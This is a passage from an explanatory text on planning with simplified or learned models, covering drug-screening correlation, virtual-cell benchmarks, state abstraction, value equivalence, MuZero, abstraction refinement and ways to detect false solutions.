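Laboratories can respond to a high failure rate by testing more drugs or by using a model that predicts patients' responses better. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) compares the two with a simple decision model.

Each candidate drug has two scores. Y is its result in the laboratory model, such as how well it shrinks tumours in mice, and R is how well it would do in patients. Both are in standard deviations above or below the average candidate, and together they follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The laboratory ranking matches the ranking in patients if ρ is 1 and is unrelated to it if ρ is 0.

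The laboratory takes a drug forward if Y is at least some threshold y*, and the drug succeeds if R is at least another threshold r*. The share of selected drugs that succeed is then

P(Y ≥ y* and R ≥ r*) / P(Y ≥ y*)

The number of candidates affects this share through the threshold y*. A laboratory that needs one drug for a clinical trial and can test 1,000 candidates can require a result in the top thousandth, at least 3.09 standard deviations above average. With 10,000 candidates, it can raise the threshold to 3.72.

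Suppose that 1 per cent of all candidates would work in patients, one of the cases that Scannell and Bosley examine. Their formula gives these success rates for the selected drugs:

| Correlation with patients | Top 1 in 1,000 selected | Top 1 in 10,000 selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |

With 1,000 candidate drugs and a correlation of 0.4, the success rate is 14 per cent. Testing ten times as many drugs raises it to 21 per cent, while increasing the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 23 per cent. When the correlation is only 0.1, testing more drugs hardly helps.

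Drugs with a laboratory score of y average ρy in patients, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. With a correlation of 0.4, drugs at the lower threshold of 3.09 average only 1.24 in patients, below the 2.33 needed to succeed. Testing ten times as many drugs raises the threshold by 0.63, which adds 0.4 × 0.63, or about 0.25, to that average. Raising the correlation by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 3.09, or about 0.31.

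Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern across much of the range they studied, and suspect that many drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 in correlation as trivial or impossible to measure. But a tenfold increase in the number of candidates is easy to count and report to a manager. The growth of docking libraries from millions to billions of molecules is a later example.

Several weak tests in a row are not a good substitute for one strong test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates would work in patients, and each test on its own would pass the top tenth. The tests correlate with one another as strongly as they do with patients' results. The last column follows from their figures:

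| Tests | Correlation | Candidates tested per success | Working drugs found among 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 14 | 71 of 100 |
| Two | 0.7 | 33 | 30 of 100 |
| Three | 0.6 | 70 | 14 of 100 |

The three weaker tests reject 86 of the 100 drugs that would have worked. The single strong test rejects only 29, and a larger share of the drugs it passes succeed.

An extra test can even lower the success rate of the selected drugs if it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with patients' results. A mouse that has no immune system and carries the same cell line as the dish could be such a test, because it leaves out two of the same things as the dish. As with docking scores, a second test with different flaws is more useful, although fewer candidates will pass both.

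The normal distribution in this model lacks the rare, large errors that made a wider search harmful in an earlier section. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. In practice, nobody can measure ρ precisely, because that would mean giving patients many drugs that had done badly in the laboratory.

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, even though laboratories became able to make and test far more molecules. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best laboratory models fell out of use because they had led to effective treatments, which left researchers with the diseases whose models predict poorly. The decision model shows that this effect could outweigh large gains in speed, but there are too few measurements of how well past models predicted patients'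 results to show that it did.

### Computer models of cells

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to an intervention. Most current versions predict gene expression, the amount of RNA a cell makes from each of its genes. The state is a list of thousands of these amounts. The action might be to switch off a gene or add a drug, and the model predicts the new list. A planner with an accurate virtual cell could search for an intervention that makes a diseased cell behave like a healthy one, without growing any cells.

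The training data come from experiments in which researchers use CRISPR to change the activity of chosen genes and then measure the RNA in each cell. Several recent models are foundation models, large neural networks that first learn general patterns from millions of cells, most of them unaltered.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with much simpler methods. In their first test, the models had to predict the effect of increasing the activity of two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half.

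One simple method predicts the effect of two changes together by adding their separate effects. For example, if a gene's expression is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after the first change and 7 after the second (invented numbers on a logarithmic scale), the method predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 after both. It doesn't use the data on pairs, but all seven neural networks had substantially larger errors.

Adding the effects is hard to beat because it is usually about right. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, and found a clear departure from the sum in only about 4 per cent. But a planner would be most interested in some of these exceptions, such as two interventions that achieve far more together than their separate effects suggest. Adding the effects cannot predict these exceptions. The neural networks could in principle, but they rarely predicted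 them and even more rarely did so correctly.

In a second test, the methods had to predict the effects of altering single genes that were not altered in the training data. The simplest method always predicted the average response to the genes that were. None of the neural networks consistently did better than this average or a simple linear model.

The best method was a linear model trained on experiments on the same genes in a different cell line. Pretraining on large collections of mostly unaltered cells helped only slightly. The sepsis planner had a similar weakness, since its records showed only what doctors had chosen to do.

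Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of the neural networks to check their code, which makes it less likely that they used the models badly. But they used only four datasets, all from established cell lines. They also note that some earlier papers had made easier comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, for instance, introduced one of the seven networks. For single genes, it compared the network with a method that predicts no change, but not with one that predicts the average response.

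### Disagreement over how to score predictions

A model with a low error is not necessarily useful for planning. The average response, for example, predicts the same result for every gene, so a planner could not use it to choose between genes.

Some researchers argue that the usual scores hide this weakness. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) points out that many changes to a cell produce a shared, generic response, so a model can get a high correlation score by predicting little else. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that misleading scores have distorted comparisons between models. It describes mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same prediction for everything. It proposes scores that focus on the genes that change and a training method that penalises mode collapse.

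Simple methods have continued to do well in other comparisons. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer present a simple method that outperformed the leading neural networks. In *Systema*, averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

But *VCBench* (2026) notes that neural networks can have an advantage on scores designed to capture responses specific to each change. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, says "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing scores to suit the intended use. For a planner, that means testing whether the interventions a model ranks highest actually work best, which none of these scores measures directly.

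### Gaming the Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a public contest in 2025 to predict the effects of switching down genes in human embryonic stem cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results. BiopharmaTrend, a trade publication, describes the rules. Teams could train on the results for 150 genes, check their progress on another 50 and then predict the effects of a final 100. The total combined three scores:

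- the differential expression score, for identifying which genes change;
- the perturbation discrimination score, for telling the effects of different interventions apart;
- the mean absolute error, for the size of the mistakes across all genes.

Some participants found ways to raise these scores without learning much about cells. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, claudiachu99 explains that the organisers had supplied the number of cells measured after each intervention. Turning down an essential gene kills cells, so a low count suggests that many other genes will have changed too. The team used these counts to try to raise its differential expression score. A planner could not do the same, because nobody knows the cell count until after the experiment.

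In a later comment, claudiachu99 wrote that the winning methods all seemed to use some biology, but that the top ones ignored the size of the effects. Size didn't matter for two of the scores, and teams found it nearly impossible to improve the third. Yet the size of a drug's effect can determine whether it helps a patient at all. The contest shows how easily teams seeking high scores can neglect what the scores are meant to measure, much as a planner's search can lead to plans that depend on errors in its model.

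Not all the results came from tricks. Turbine, a company whose team came third in a ranking with a wider range of scores, concludes in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that, with relevant data, some predictions can come close to the reproducibility of laboratory experiments. It also says that the contest was too easy to establish much more, and that RNA is only an indirect sign of the cell's condition. Turbine recommends testing virtual cells on the outcome users care about, such as whether a drug kills the cell.

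The next contest is harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams will receive no training set and must predict responses in six cell lines without having trained their models on altered cells from those lines. They will get only measurements of the unaltered cells and a list of genes, which rules out the trick with cell counts.

### A drug combination that a virtual cell proposed

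In October 2025, researchers from Google and Yale University reported a virtual-cell prediction that they had confirmed in the laboratory. Their model, C2S-Scale, is a language model with 27 billion parameters that represents each cell as a "sentence" of gene names, ordered from most to least active.

The researchers wanted to make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and T cells attack cells that display abnormal fragments. Many tumours escape attack by displaying too few fragments. Interferon, an immune signalling protein, increases antigen presentation, but the interferon signal in a tumour is often too weak. The researchers looked for a drug that would strengthen a weak interferon signal but have little effect without one.

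Researchers used C2S-Scale to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one based on patients' tumour samples with some immune activity and the other on isolated cell lines with no immune activity. They then looked for drugs with a strong predicted effect only in the first setting. An ordinary screen on cancer cells would reject such a drug, just as it would reject a checkpoint inhibitor.

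The model identified silmitasertib, a drug that blocks the enzyme CK2 and was already in clinical trials for cancer. The team tested it on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone did not affect antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together they raised antigen presentation by about 50 per cent.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on old data, because the team made the prediction before the experiment and the drug's effect depended on interferon as predicted. The result also shows that adding a little detail to a model, here the immune setting, can recover a solution that a coarser model excludes. But one success does not show how many of the model's other suggestions would fail, and the experiment measured antigen presentation, not whether T cells killed more tumour cells or patients lived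 longer.

Google released the model for other researchers to use, and said teams at Yale were studying how the combination works and testing more of the model's predictions. Before doctors could use the combination for this purpose, it would have to work in animals and then in clinical trials. Mice without T cells would be a poor choice for the animal tests, because the extra antigen presentation could not help them.

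## Choosing how much detail to keep

The researchers who used C2S-Scale could have added many details besides the tumour's immune setting, but each would have taken more data and computing time. A modeller can weigh the benefits of detail against its costs by calculating, for each possible model,

net value = J_world(π) − cost of building and searching the model

where π is the plan that scores best in that model.

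Suppose a hospital can choose between three models of the invented tumour. The first tracks only the total number of cells, the second adds resistant cells and competition, and the third also tracks where each cell is. The costs and the third model's result are invented too. We measure costs in the relapse-free months that the same money would buy for other patients, so that we can compare them with the benefits.

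| Model | Months before relapse under its plan | Cost in months | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cells | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Resistant cells and competition | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Position of every cell | 42 | 15 | 27 |

The second model is the best choice. If the hospital relied on the models' own predictions, it would choose the first, which predicts a cure within ten months. The best choice also depends on how often the hospital will use the model. If the resources a model requires are spread over ten similar patients, the third model is best, with 40.5 months per patient against 39.4 for the second.

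The figures for months before relapse are the hard ones to get, because nobody knows how long a schedule delays relapse until patients have tried it. The hospital would have to estimate them from trials or past cases.

### How people simplify a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people make a similar trade-off. They describe a task as a set of cause-effect relationships, of which a person considers only some. In their example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across a living room but ignores the couch behind them, and stumbles over it. The value of a simplified picture c is

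U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to that picture, U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of relationships considered.

The researchers tested this idea with mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles, and participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal. The theory assumes that everyone takes the wall into account and chooses which obstacles to consider, so each maze has 2⁷, or 128, possible simplified versions. Each step and each obstacle considered lowers the score by one point, so an obstacle is worth considering only if doing so saves more than one step.

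After each of 12 mazes, 161 people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should consider. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, once by the theory and once by people's ratings, and the two divisions had a correlation of about 0.52.

To test whether people simply notice whatever lies close to their route, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. The theory also predicted how well people remembered the obstacles in these mazes. It still helped explain their memory after the researchers accounted for the results of two control groups, one that saw the same mazes without solving them and one that followed a marked trail. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved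 the mouse over them, and participants tended to uncover the ones the theory selected and look at them for longer.

Ho and colleagues found a correlation between attention and the best choice, but this doesn't show that people reach the best choice, so their conclusion that people "optimally balance" simplicity and usefulness is too strong. The study also doesn't explain how people decide what to ignore. A computer calculated the theory's predictions by planning in all 128 versions of each maze and testing every plan in the full one. That takes far more computation than planning once in the full maze, so an AI planner that chose its level of detail this way wouldn't reduce its computation on a single task.

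### When more detail makes plans worse

With a fixed amount of computation, a more detailed model can lead to a worse plan even if its predictions are more accurate. Suppose a planner has time to compare about a million treatment schedules. If it chooses between treatment and rest each month, it can compare every schedule for the next 20 months, because there are 2²⁰, or about a million, of them. If it chooses each week, it can plan only 20 weeks ahead. In the invented tumour, continuous treatment still looks excellent at 20 weeks because the relapse doesn't come until month 20.

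A fixed amount of data has a similar effect. Suppose a patient's chance of surviving a treatment depends on one measurement and ranges evenly from 20 to 80 per cent. A modeller sorts past patients into equal groups by that measurement, then uses each group's survival rate to predict the chances of everyone in it. The prediction is wrong partly because the patients in a group differ, and partly because a rate based on few patients varies by chance. The table gives the typical size of the errors in percentage points:

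| Number of groups | Error from merging patients | Total error with 1,000 records | Total error with 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 records, the best number of groups is six or seven, and using 50 makes predictions about twice as bad as using five. With 100,000 records, the best number is about 30, so a hundred times as much data raises the best number of groups less than fivefold.

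The bound for merged states in the sepsis section covers only the error from merging, so it always favours finer groups. But finer groups also leave fewer observations for each estimate. Doubling the number of states in the AI Clinician would have halved the average number of observations for each combination of state and dose, which was already small. Scarce data favour coarser states for much the same reason that they favour shorter planning horizons.

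### Speed and quality on a grid

In *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions*, Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012) measured what a planner gains and loses by dropping detail. In one test, an agent had to travel between randomly chosen squares on an empty 100 × 100 grid. Each move took it in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time and in each of the other three directions 10 per cent of the time.

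The experiment compared a standard solver, which finds the best policy for all 10,000 squares, with a planner that uses simplified versions of the grid. Level 0 keeps every square but treats each move as certain to succeed. Levels 1 to 5 group the squares by repeatedly merging states two at a time. An action at these levels is a small policy that takes the agent from one group to a neighbouring one.

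Level 0 needed 0.5 to 0.73 per cent of the standard solver's time, and its routes were only slightly worse. Each coarser level was faster but gave worse routes. Every level had settings that no other setting beat on both speed and quality, so no level was best overall.

Isaza and colleagues also report that planning on grids was typically about 30 times faster, with routes about 25 per cent worse than the best ones. In a harder problem, where a river current impeded some moves, planning was about 800 times faster and the routes were about 40 per cent worse. A longer route may be acceptable for a video game character that has to move at once, but few doctors would accept a similar loss in the quality of a treatment plan to save a few minutes of computing.

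Nearly all the time saved on the large grid came from ignoring chance, not from merging squares. This did little harm, probably because the policy has an action for every square and a slip on an empty grid adds only a step or two. Ignoring chance would be much riskier beside a cliff. In a separate test on a smaller grid, the simplified planner's routes got worse as the researchers made moves less reliable, although its speed advantage grew.

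Preparing the simplified levels also takes time, about 100 seconds for a grid of this size. The preparation doesn't depend on the goal, so the program can reuse the levels for every new destination. As with the hospital's third model, the preparation may be worthwhile for a thousand plans even if it takes too long for one.

### Keeping only what affects decisions

So far, each model has tried to predict the next state as well as its level of detail allows. A modeller can instead ask only that the model give the right values. To evaluate a policy, many planners repeat a calculation called the Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward r to the discounted average value v of the possible next states:

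new value = r + γ × (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …)

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent, for given sets of policies and value functions, if the Bellman update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

In an invented example, a robot's world has two states, the east and west halves of an office. Whenever the robot moves, it ends up in the east half 70 per cent of the time and in the west half 30 per cent of the time. A simpler model predicts that it always ends up in the east half. The immediate reward is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot's goal is a charger equally close to both halves, each half might be worth 10 points. The update then gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 in both models, so the simpler model is as good as the true one for this goal.

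If the robot's goal instead makes the east half worth 10 points and the west half worth nothing, the correct update is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, but the simpler model still gives 9. Only a model with a 70 per cent chance of the east half gives the right answer for this goal.

Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or value functions to the sets can only reduce the number of value-equivalent models. If the sets include every possible policy and function, only a perfect model qualifies. Adding functions doesn't always make the requirement stricter, because a model that is right for a few functions is also right for every weighted sum of them.

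The usual way of fitting a model is to choose the one that makes the observed data most likely, but this can miss a better model. Suppose a robot's move leaves it where it is 50 per cent of the time, takes it to a charger 40 per cent of the time and gets it stuck in a corner 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the model is so simple that it has to give the charger and the corner equal probabilities. The usual method then gives the three outcomes probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If only the charger has value, a model with 20, 40 and 40 per cent gives the move exactly the right value, although its other two probabilities are wrong. That model would be bad for a robot that needs to avoid the corner, because it makes the risk look four times as high as it is.

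The researchers fitted models of limited size in both ways and planned with them on small tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, and the advantage was largest when the models were most restricted.

### A game player that does not predict the board

The best-known program of this kind is MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced. AlphaZero, its predecessor, searched with the exact rules of each game. MuZero searches with a learned model made up of three functions:

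- The first turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The third takes a hidden state, and predicts its value and which moves are promising.

To choose a move, MuZero applies the first function once, then uses the other two to explore possible sequences of moves, concentrating on those that look best. In training, it runs the model along moves from recorded games and adjusts all three functions to improve their predictions of rewards, values and good moves. The training does not require a hidden state to match the board.

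MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and set a new standard on Atari video games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers also trained MuZero to predict its observations. This made the model slightly more accurate but did not change the program's behaviour in any important way, so MuZero seems to have lost little on those tasks by not predicting observations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents MuZero as the main example of a value-equivalent model.

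*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) later found that the model can become less accurate as a policy differs more from those that produced its training data, and that it is especially unreliable for policies absent from that data. We would expect this from the theory of Grimm and colleagues, because value equivalence for one set of policies doesn't guarantee it for others. The weakness matters because a planner is useful mainly for finding policies better than the ones already tried.

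MuZero's search partly hides the problem because the third function directs it towards moves similar to those in its training data, where the model is more reliable. When the researchers made the search treat all moves as equally promising, the learned model fell further behind a perfect model in every task tested except the Atari game Breakout. In Breakout, searching more with the learned model improved play, but never beyond the level the program reached by following the third function's suggestions without searching. Like the AI Clinician's restriction to common treatments, favouring familiar moves can exclude better plans.

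In medicine, the missing detail could do more harm than in a game. A model might be trained to predict survival from records in which no treatment affects the kidneys and kidney function makes no difference to the outcome. It can drop kidney function without losing accuracy on those records. If a planner then considers a new drug that builds up in patients with weak kidneys, the model's prediction will be the same however weak a patient's kidneys are. A doctor would find the omission hard to spot, because nobody can compare the model's list of hidden numbers with a blood test.

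### Learning a model that serves many goals

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris try to keep enough detail for many goals without keeping everything. They start with the agent's skills, such as walking a fixed distance north. A neural network then learns a coarse state that is as informative as possible about whether the agent can use each skill and what the skill will do. The coarse state does not depend on any particular goal.

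They prove a limit on the resulting error. Suppose that in every state the coarse model's predicted rewards are wrong by at most ρ, and its outcome probabilities differ from the true ones by at most d in total. The value of any policy that plans with the coarse states is then wrong by at most

(ρ + γ × V_max × d)/(1 − γ)

where V_max is the highest possible value. With exact rewards, a discount factor of 0.9, a highest value of 10 and 1 per cent of the probability in the wrong place (which makes d 0.02), the limit is 1.8 points out of 10.

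The theorem requires small errors in every state, but the training method reduces only the average error over the states in the data. A rare state can therefore have a large error even if training goes well, and a planner may favour plans that lead to it. Modellers can aim to meet the theorem's condition, but finishing the training does not show that they have met it.

One of their experiments used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Its full state has 29 numbers describing its position in the maze and the configuration and movement of its body. The researchers gave it eight skills for walking in different directions. The learned coarse state kept the robot's position and the orientation of its torso but dropped most information about its legs, because the walking skills already control them. In a second task, steering a ball around obstacles, the network learned from images to keep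 the ball's position and drop its speed.

The researchers then used one pretrained maze model for nine different goals, so the agent had to learn only where the reward was for each goal. It learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, predecessors of Dreamer 4 that build their models by learning to reconstruct what the agent observes. The results are encouraging, but all nine goals were places in the same maze, so the robot's position was enough information for each. If the next task were to press a button with one leg, the coarse state would lack information the robot needs, and its set of skills would also be inadequate.

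### Changing the level of detail along the way

A model does not need the same detail everywhere. *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning* (Baum, Nicholson and Dix, 2014) describes a robot on a grid with three doors. Whether a door is open matters only when the robot is about to go through it, so the model can record this only for squares within two steps of that door. As the robot moves and the plan develops, the planner changes which facts it keeps in which places. In the paper's tests, the planner found solutions while considering far fewer states than the full model contains. Ho and colleagues similarly extended their theory to allow for people changing which obstacles they consider as they plan different parts of a route.

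Switching between levels of detail can also create false solutions. Suppose the model gives a door it has ignored an even chance of being open when the robot comes near, and the robot arrives to find it closed. In this problem, each attempt to open a door succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, so opening it takes ten attempts on average. But if the robot steps out of the two-step zone, the model discards the information that the door is closed. Stepping out and back takes about 2.5 time steps, because one move in five fails, and the model then predicts an even chance that the door will be open. The planner thus calculates that walking back and forth will lead to an open door in about five steps on average, while the real door stays shut. Baum and colleagues had to change the planning algorithm to prevent this.

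A medical planner could make the same mistake. Suppose an antibiotic cures half of patients because the other half have resistant infections, and the planner's model leaves out resistance. If the model treats each course of the drug as an independent 50 per cent chance of a cure, it predicts that three courses will cure 87.5 per cent of patients. In reality the second and third courses cure nobody, so the cure rate stays at 50 per cent.

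## Detecting false solutions and repairing the model

A doctor who followed the three-course antibiotic plan would learn that something was wrong when the second course cured nobody. A planner with a more detailed model can sometimes find the failure before any patient takes the drug. Without a more detailed model, somebody has to try the plan, or the planner has to avoid plans whose predictions look unreliable.

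### Splitting a state where a plan fails

Engineers who check large systems for errors often start with a coarse model and add detail only where the model gives a wrong answer, a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning* (Seipp and Helmert, 2018) adapts this method to planning problems in which each action's outcome is certain.

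Their program needs a detailed model, a starting state and a goal. It first merges all the detailed states into one coarse state, then repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest plan in the coarse model.
2. Replay that plan in the detailed model, one action at a time.
3. If the plan works, stop. Otherwise, find the first failure and split the coarse state where it happened, so that the same failure cannot occur again.

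A replay can fail in three ways. An action may be impossible, it may lead to a coarse state other than the one predicted, or the plan may run to its end without reaching the goal.

In their example, a robot in room A has to take a ball to room B. The robot can be in either room, and the ball can be in room A, in room B or in the gripper, which makes six detailed states. After two splits, the coarse model has three states:

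- the robot is in room A and the ball is not yet in room B;
- the robot is in room B and the ball is not yet in room B;
- the ball is in room B, wherever the robot is.

The optimal coarse plan is to move to room B and drop the ball. In the replay, the robot moves but has nothing to drop, because the ball is still in room A. The program therefore splits the second state according to whether the robot holds the ball.

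The next coarse plan has the same two actions, but now it relies on the move ending with the ball in the gripper. The replay ends in the other half of the split state, so the program splits the first state in the same way. The optimal plan in the resulting five-state model is to grab the ball, move and drop it, which works.

Each coarse model in this process is an over-approximation, so each split can only remove false plans. With unlimited time and memory, the program always finds an optimal real plan or proves that no real plan exists.

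In practice, refinement often runs out of time. *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement* (Seipp and Helmert, 2013) describes an early version that made tens of thousands of splits in a few minutes. But later splits help less. By a common rule of thumb, making the shortest coarse plan one step longer, and so more realistic, may require twice as many states.

The 2018 paper tests the method on 1,667 tasks from planning competitions, with up to 15 minutes for refinement. On most of them, a single coarse model still had no working plan when the time was up. The program then used the unfinished model as a guide. The cost of the cheapest coarse plan from a state is never more than the true cost, so a search of the detailed model can use it to decide which states to examine first. The results with a total limit of 30 minutes were:

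| Guide for the detailed search | Tasks solved out of 1,667 |
|---|---|
| One refined coarse model | 682 |
| Several, each for a different goal or necessary intermediate step | 790 |
| iPDB, an older method that selects which variables to keep | 860 |

Using several coarse models helps only if they cover different parts of the task. When Seipp and Helmert divided the time among ten models of the whole task, the program still solved 682 tasks, but with 1,000 models it solved only 515.

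### A checker that gives reasons

The detailed model can be a different kind of program from the planner. For robots, Srivastava and colleagues propose pairing an abstract planner with a separate program that checks the geometry. They borrow the design from logic solvers that handle arithmetic. One part of such a solver looks for an answer while treating statements like "a + 2 < b" as simply true or false. A second part checks the arithmetic and, if the answer is impossible, returns a rule that excludes it.

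Suppose the planner proposes picking up a block that stands behind another. The geometry program finds no clear path and reports that the front block is in the way. The planner adds this fact to its model and proposes moving the front block first. The loop continues until a plan passes the check or the planner runs out of plans.

A checker saves more work if it gives a general reason for rejecting a plan than if it only rejects it. Suppose the planner could first put some other block in any of 100 irrelevant places, producing 100 plans with the same flaw. A checker that only rejects plans would have to examine each one, but knowing that the front block is in the way lets the planner rule out all 100 at once.

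A wrong reason for rejecting a plan excludes just as many plans as a correct one. Suppose the geometry program stops searching after a minute and reports that the arm cannot reach the block. If a path does exist, the planner will never again propose a plan that uses it. The program should report a block as unreachable only if it has proved that no path exists. Otherwise, it should reject only that plan or search for longer.

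Both methods depend on a trustworthy detailed model. If the detailed model of a tumour also left out resistant cells, the replay would confirm the false cure. Roboticists often have an accurate geometric model to check plans against, but the only way to test a drug schedule completely may be to give it to a patient.

### Retraining on failed attempts

When no trustworthy detailed model exists, modellers can run the plan, record what happens and train the model on the results. Sommer and Schilling did this with the simulated robot arm whose world models predicted successful grasps when the gripper had missed the cube.

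In each round, their planner, RP1, made 3,600 attempts at the training tasks. They mixed recordings of these attempts with an equal amount of the original expert data, trained the world model briefly on the mixture, and retrained RP1 in the corrected model. They ran two rounds and kept the result of whichever round did better on a separate set of tasks.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
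|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The paper labels the rescaled score "hard", but it comes from the same attempts, not from harder tasks. The score is the planner's improvement over the do-nothing success rate of 56 per cent, as a share of the largest improvement possible. With LeWorldModel, for example, the planner succeeds in 92.7 per cent of attempts, so its rescaled score is (92.7 − 56)/(100 − 56), or 83.4 per cent.

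Retraining cut the failure rate with PLDM by more than half. With LeWorldModel, it added only three or four successes on 150 test tasks, and a second round did not help. False grasps became much rarer but did not disappear, and Sommer and Schilling do not know when they will recur. A retrained model can still be wrong about situations that the old plans never reached, and the new plans may reach them.

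This repair also needs many failures. A simulated robot arm can miss a cube thousands of times without doing any harm, but the first trial of adaptive abiraterone had only 17 men on the adaptive schedule.

More data will not help if the state omits a fact needed to predict the outcome. The coarse tumour model treats all tumours of a million cells alike, although another month of treatment shrinks the tumour at month 3 and lets it double at month 10. Training the model on the relapse just replaces one error with another. The modeller has to add the resistant cells, or at least the treatment history, to the state.

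### Corrections from people

Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair a model without running any plans. In their method, RENEW, a person compares two simulated runs and picks the more realistic one. If asked instead to pick the run that does the task better, the person might choose a route through a wall because it is shorter.

The training rule compares each answer with the probabilities that the model gives the two runs. If these are p₁ and p₂, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first run is

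p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model makes a run through a wall four times as likely as a run around it. The predicted chance that the person finds the run through the wall more realistic is then 80 per cent. If the person chooses the run around the wall, training lowers the probability of passing through the wall and raises the probability of going around it.

One comparison gives little information about a model with many possible transitions. In tests, models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to become roughly as accurate as models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and asks mostly about places where several versions of it disagree. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, while the same number from randomly chosen places raised it to 93.2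 per cent. RENEW also improved the pretrained model for the box-pushing game Sokoban, which untargeted comparisons made worse.

In these tests, a program that knew the true rules gave the answers instead of people, and it always chose the run closer to the truth. People would make mistakes, and they would be useful only where errors are obvious. They could see that a robot has passed through a wall, for example, but an oncologist shown two simulated tumours could not see which has a realistic number of resistant cells.

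### Penalising uncertain plans

A planner can also try to avoid false solutions in advance. One common method trains an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same data with random differences between them. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. The planner scores each plan by the average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement, which is a form of pessimism. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names two well-known methods of this kind from 2020. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain regions.

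Suppose three models predict the number of months before relapse under three drug schedules, and the penalty is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. The numbers are invented.

| Schedule | Three predictions | Average | Average minus penalty | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19, 20, 21 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| New schedule B | 12, 36, 42 | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| New schedule C | 16, 28, 34 | 26 | 8 | 30 |

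Without a penalty, the planner chooses schedule B, a false solution that gives the patient only 12 months. With the penalty, it chooses the standard schedule, which gives 20 months. But the penalty also excludes schedule C, which would have given 30 months, because nobody has tried C and the models disagree about it.

A smaller penalty could fix this example. If the planner subtracts 0.35 times the gap, it chooses schedule C by a narrow margin. With a weight of 0.3 it goes back to schedule B, and with 0.4 to the standard schedule. A hospital couldn't find the right weight without knowing the last column.

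Worst-case planning, also called robust planning, compares plans by their lowest predictions. It selects the standard schedule here, because 19 is higher than 12 or 16. If one of the models is correct, the plan will do at least as well as its lowest prediction, but this isn't guaranteed if every model is wrong. For example, three models that all omit resistant cells may make nearly the same prediction of a cure that will never happen, and neither the penalty nor the worst case would reveal the problem.

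Worst-case planning can also exclude plans that work if the planner picks the worst model again at every step. Suppose one of two antibiotics will cure a patient, but nobody knows which. Giving one and then the other works in both possible models. But such a planner assumes that the first drug is the wrong one when the doctor gives it, and then that the second is, so it finds no reliable plan. To avoid this, the modeller has to record that the drug that works stays the same throughout treatment.

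### Exploring within limits

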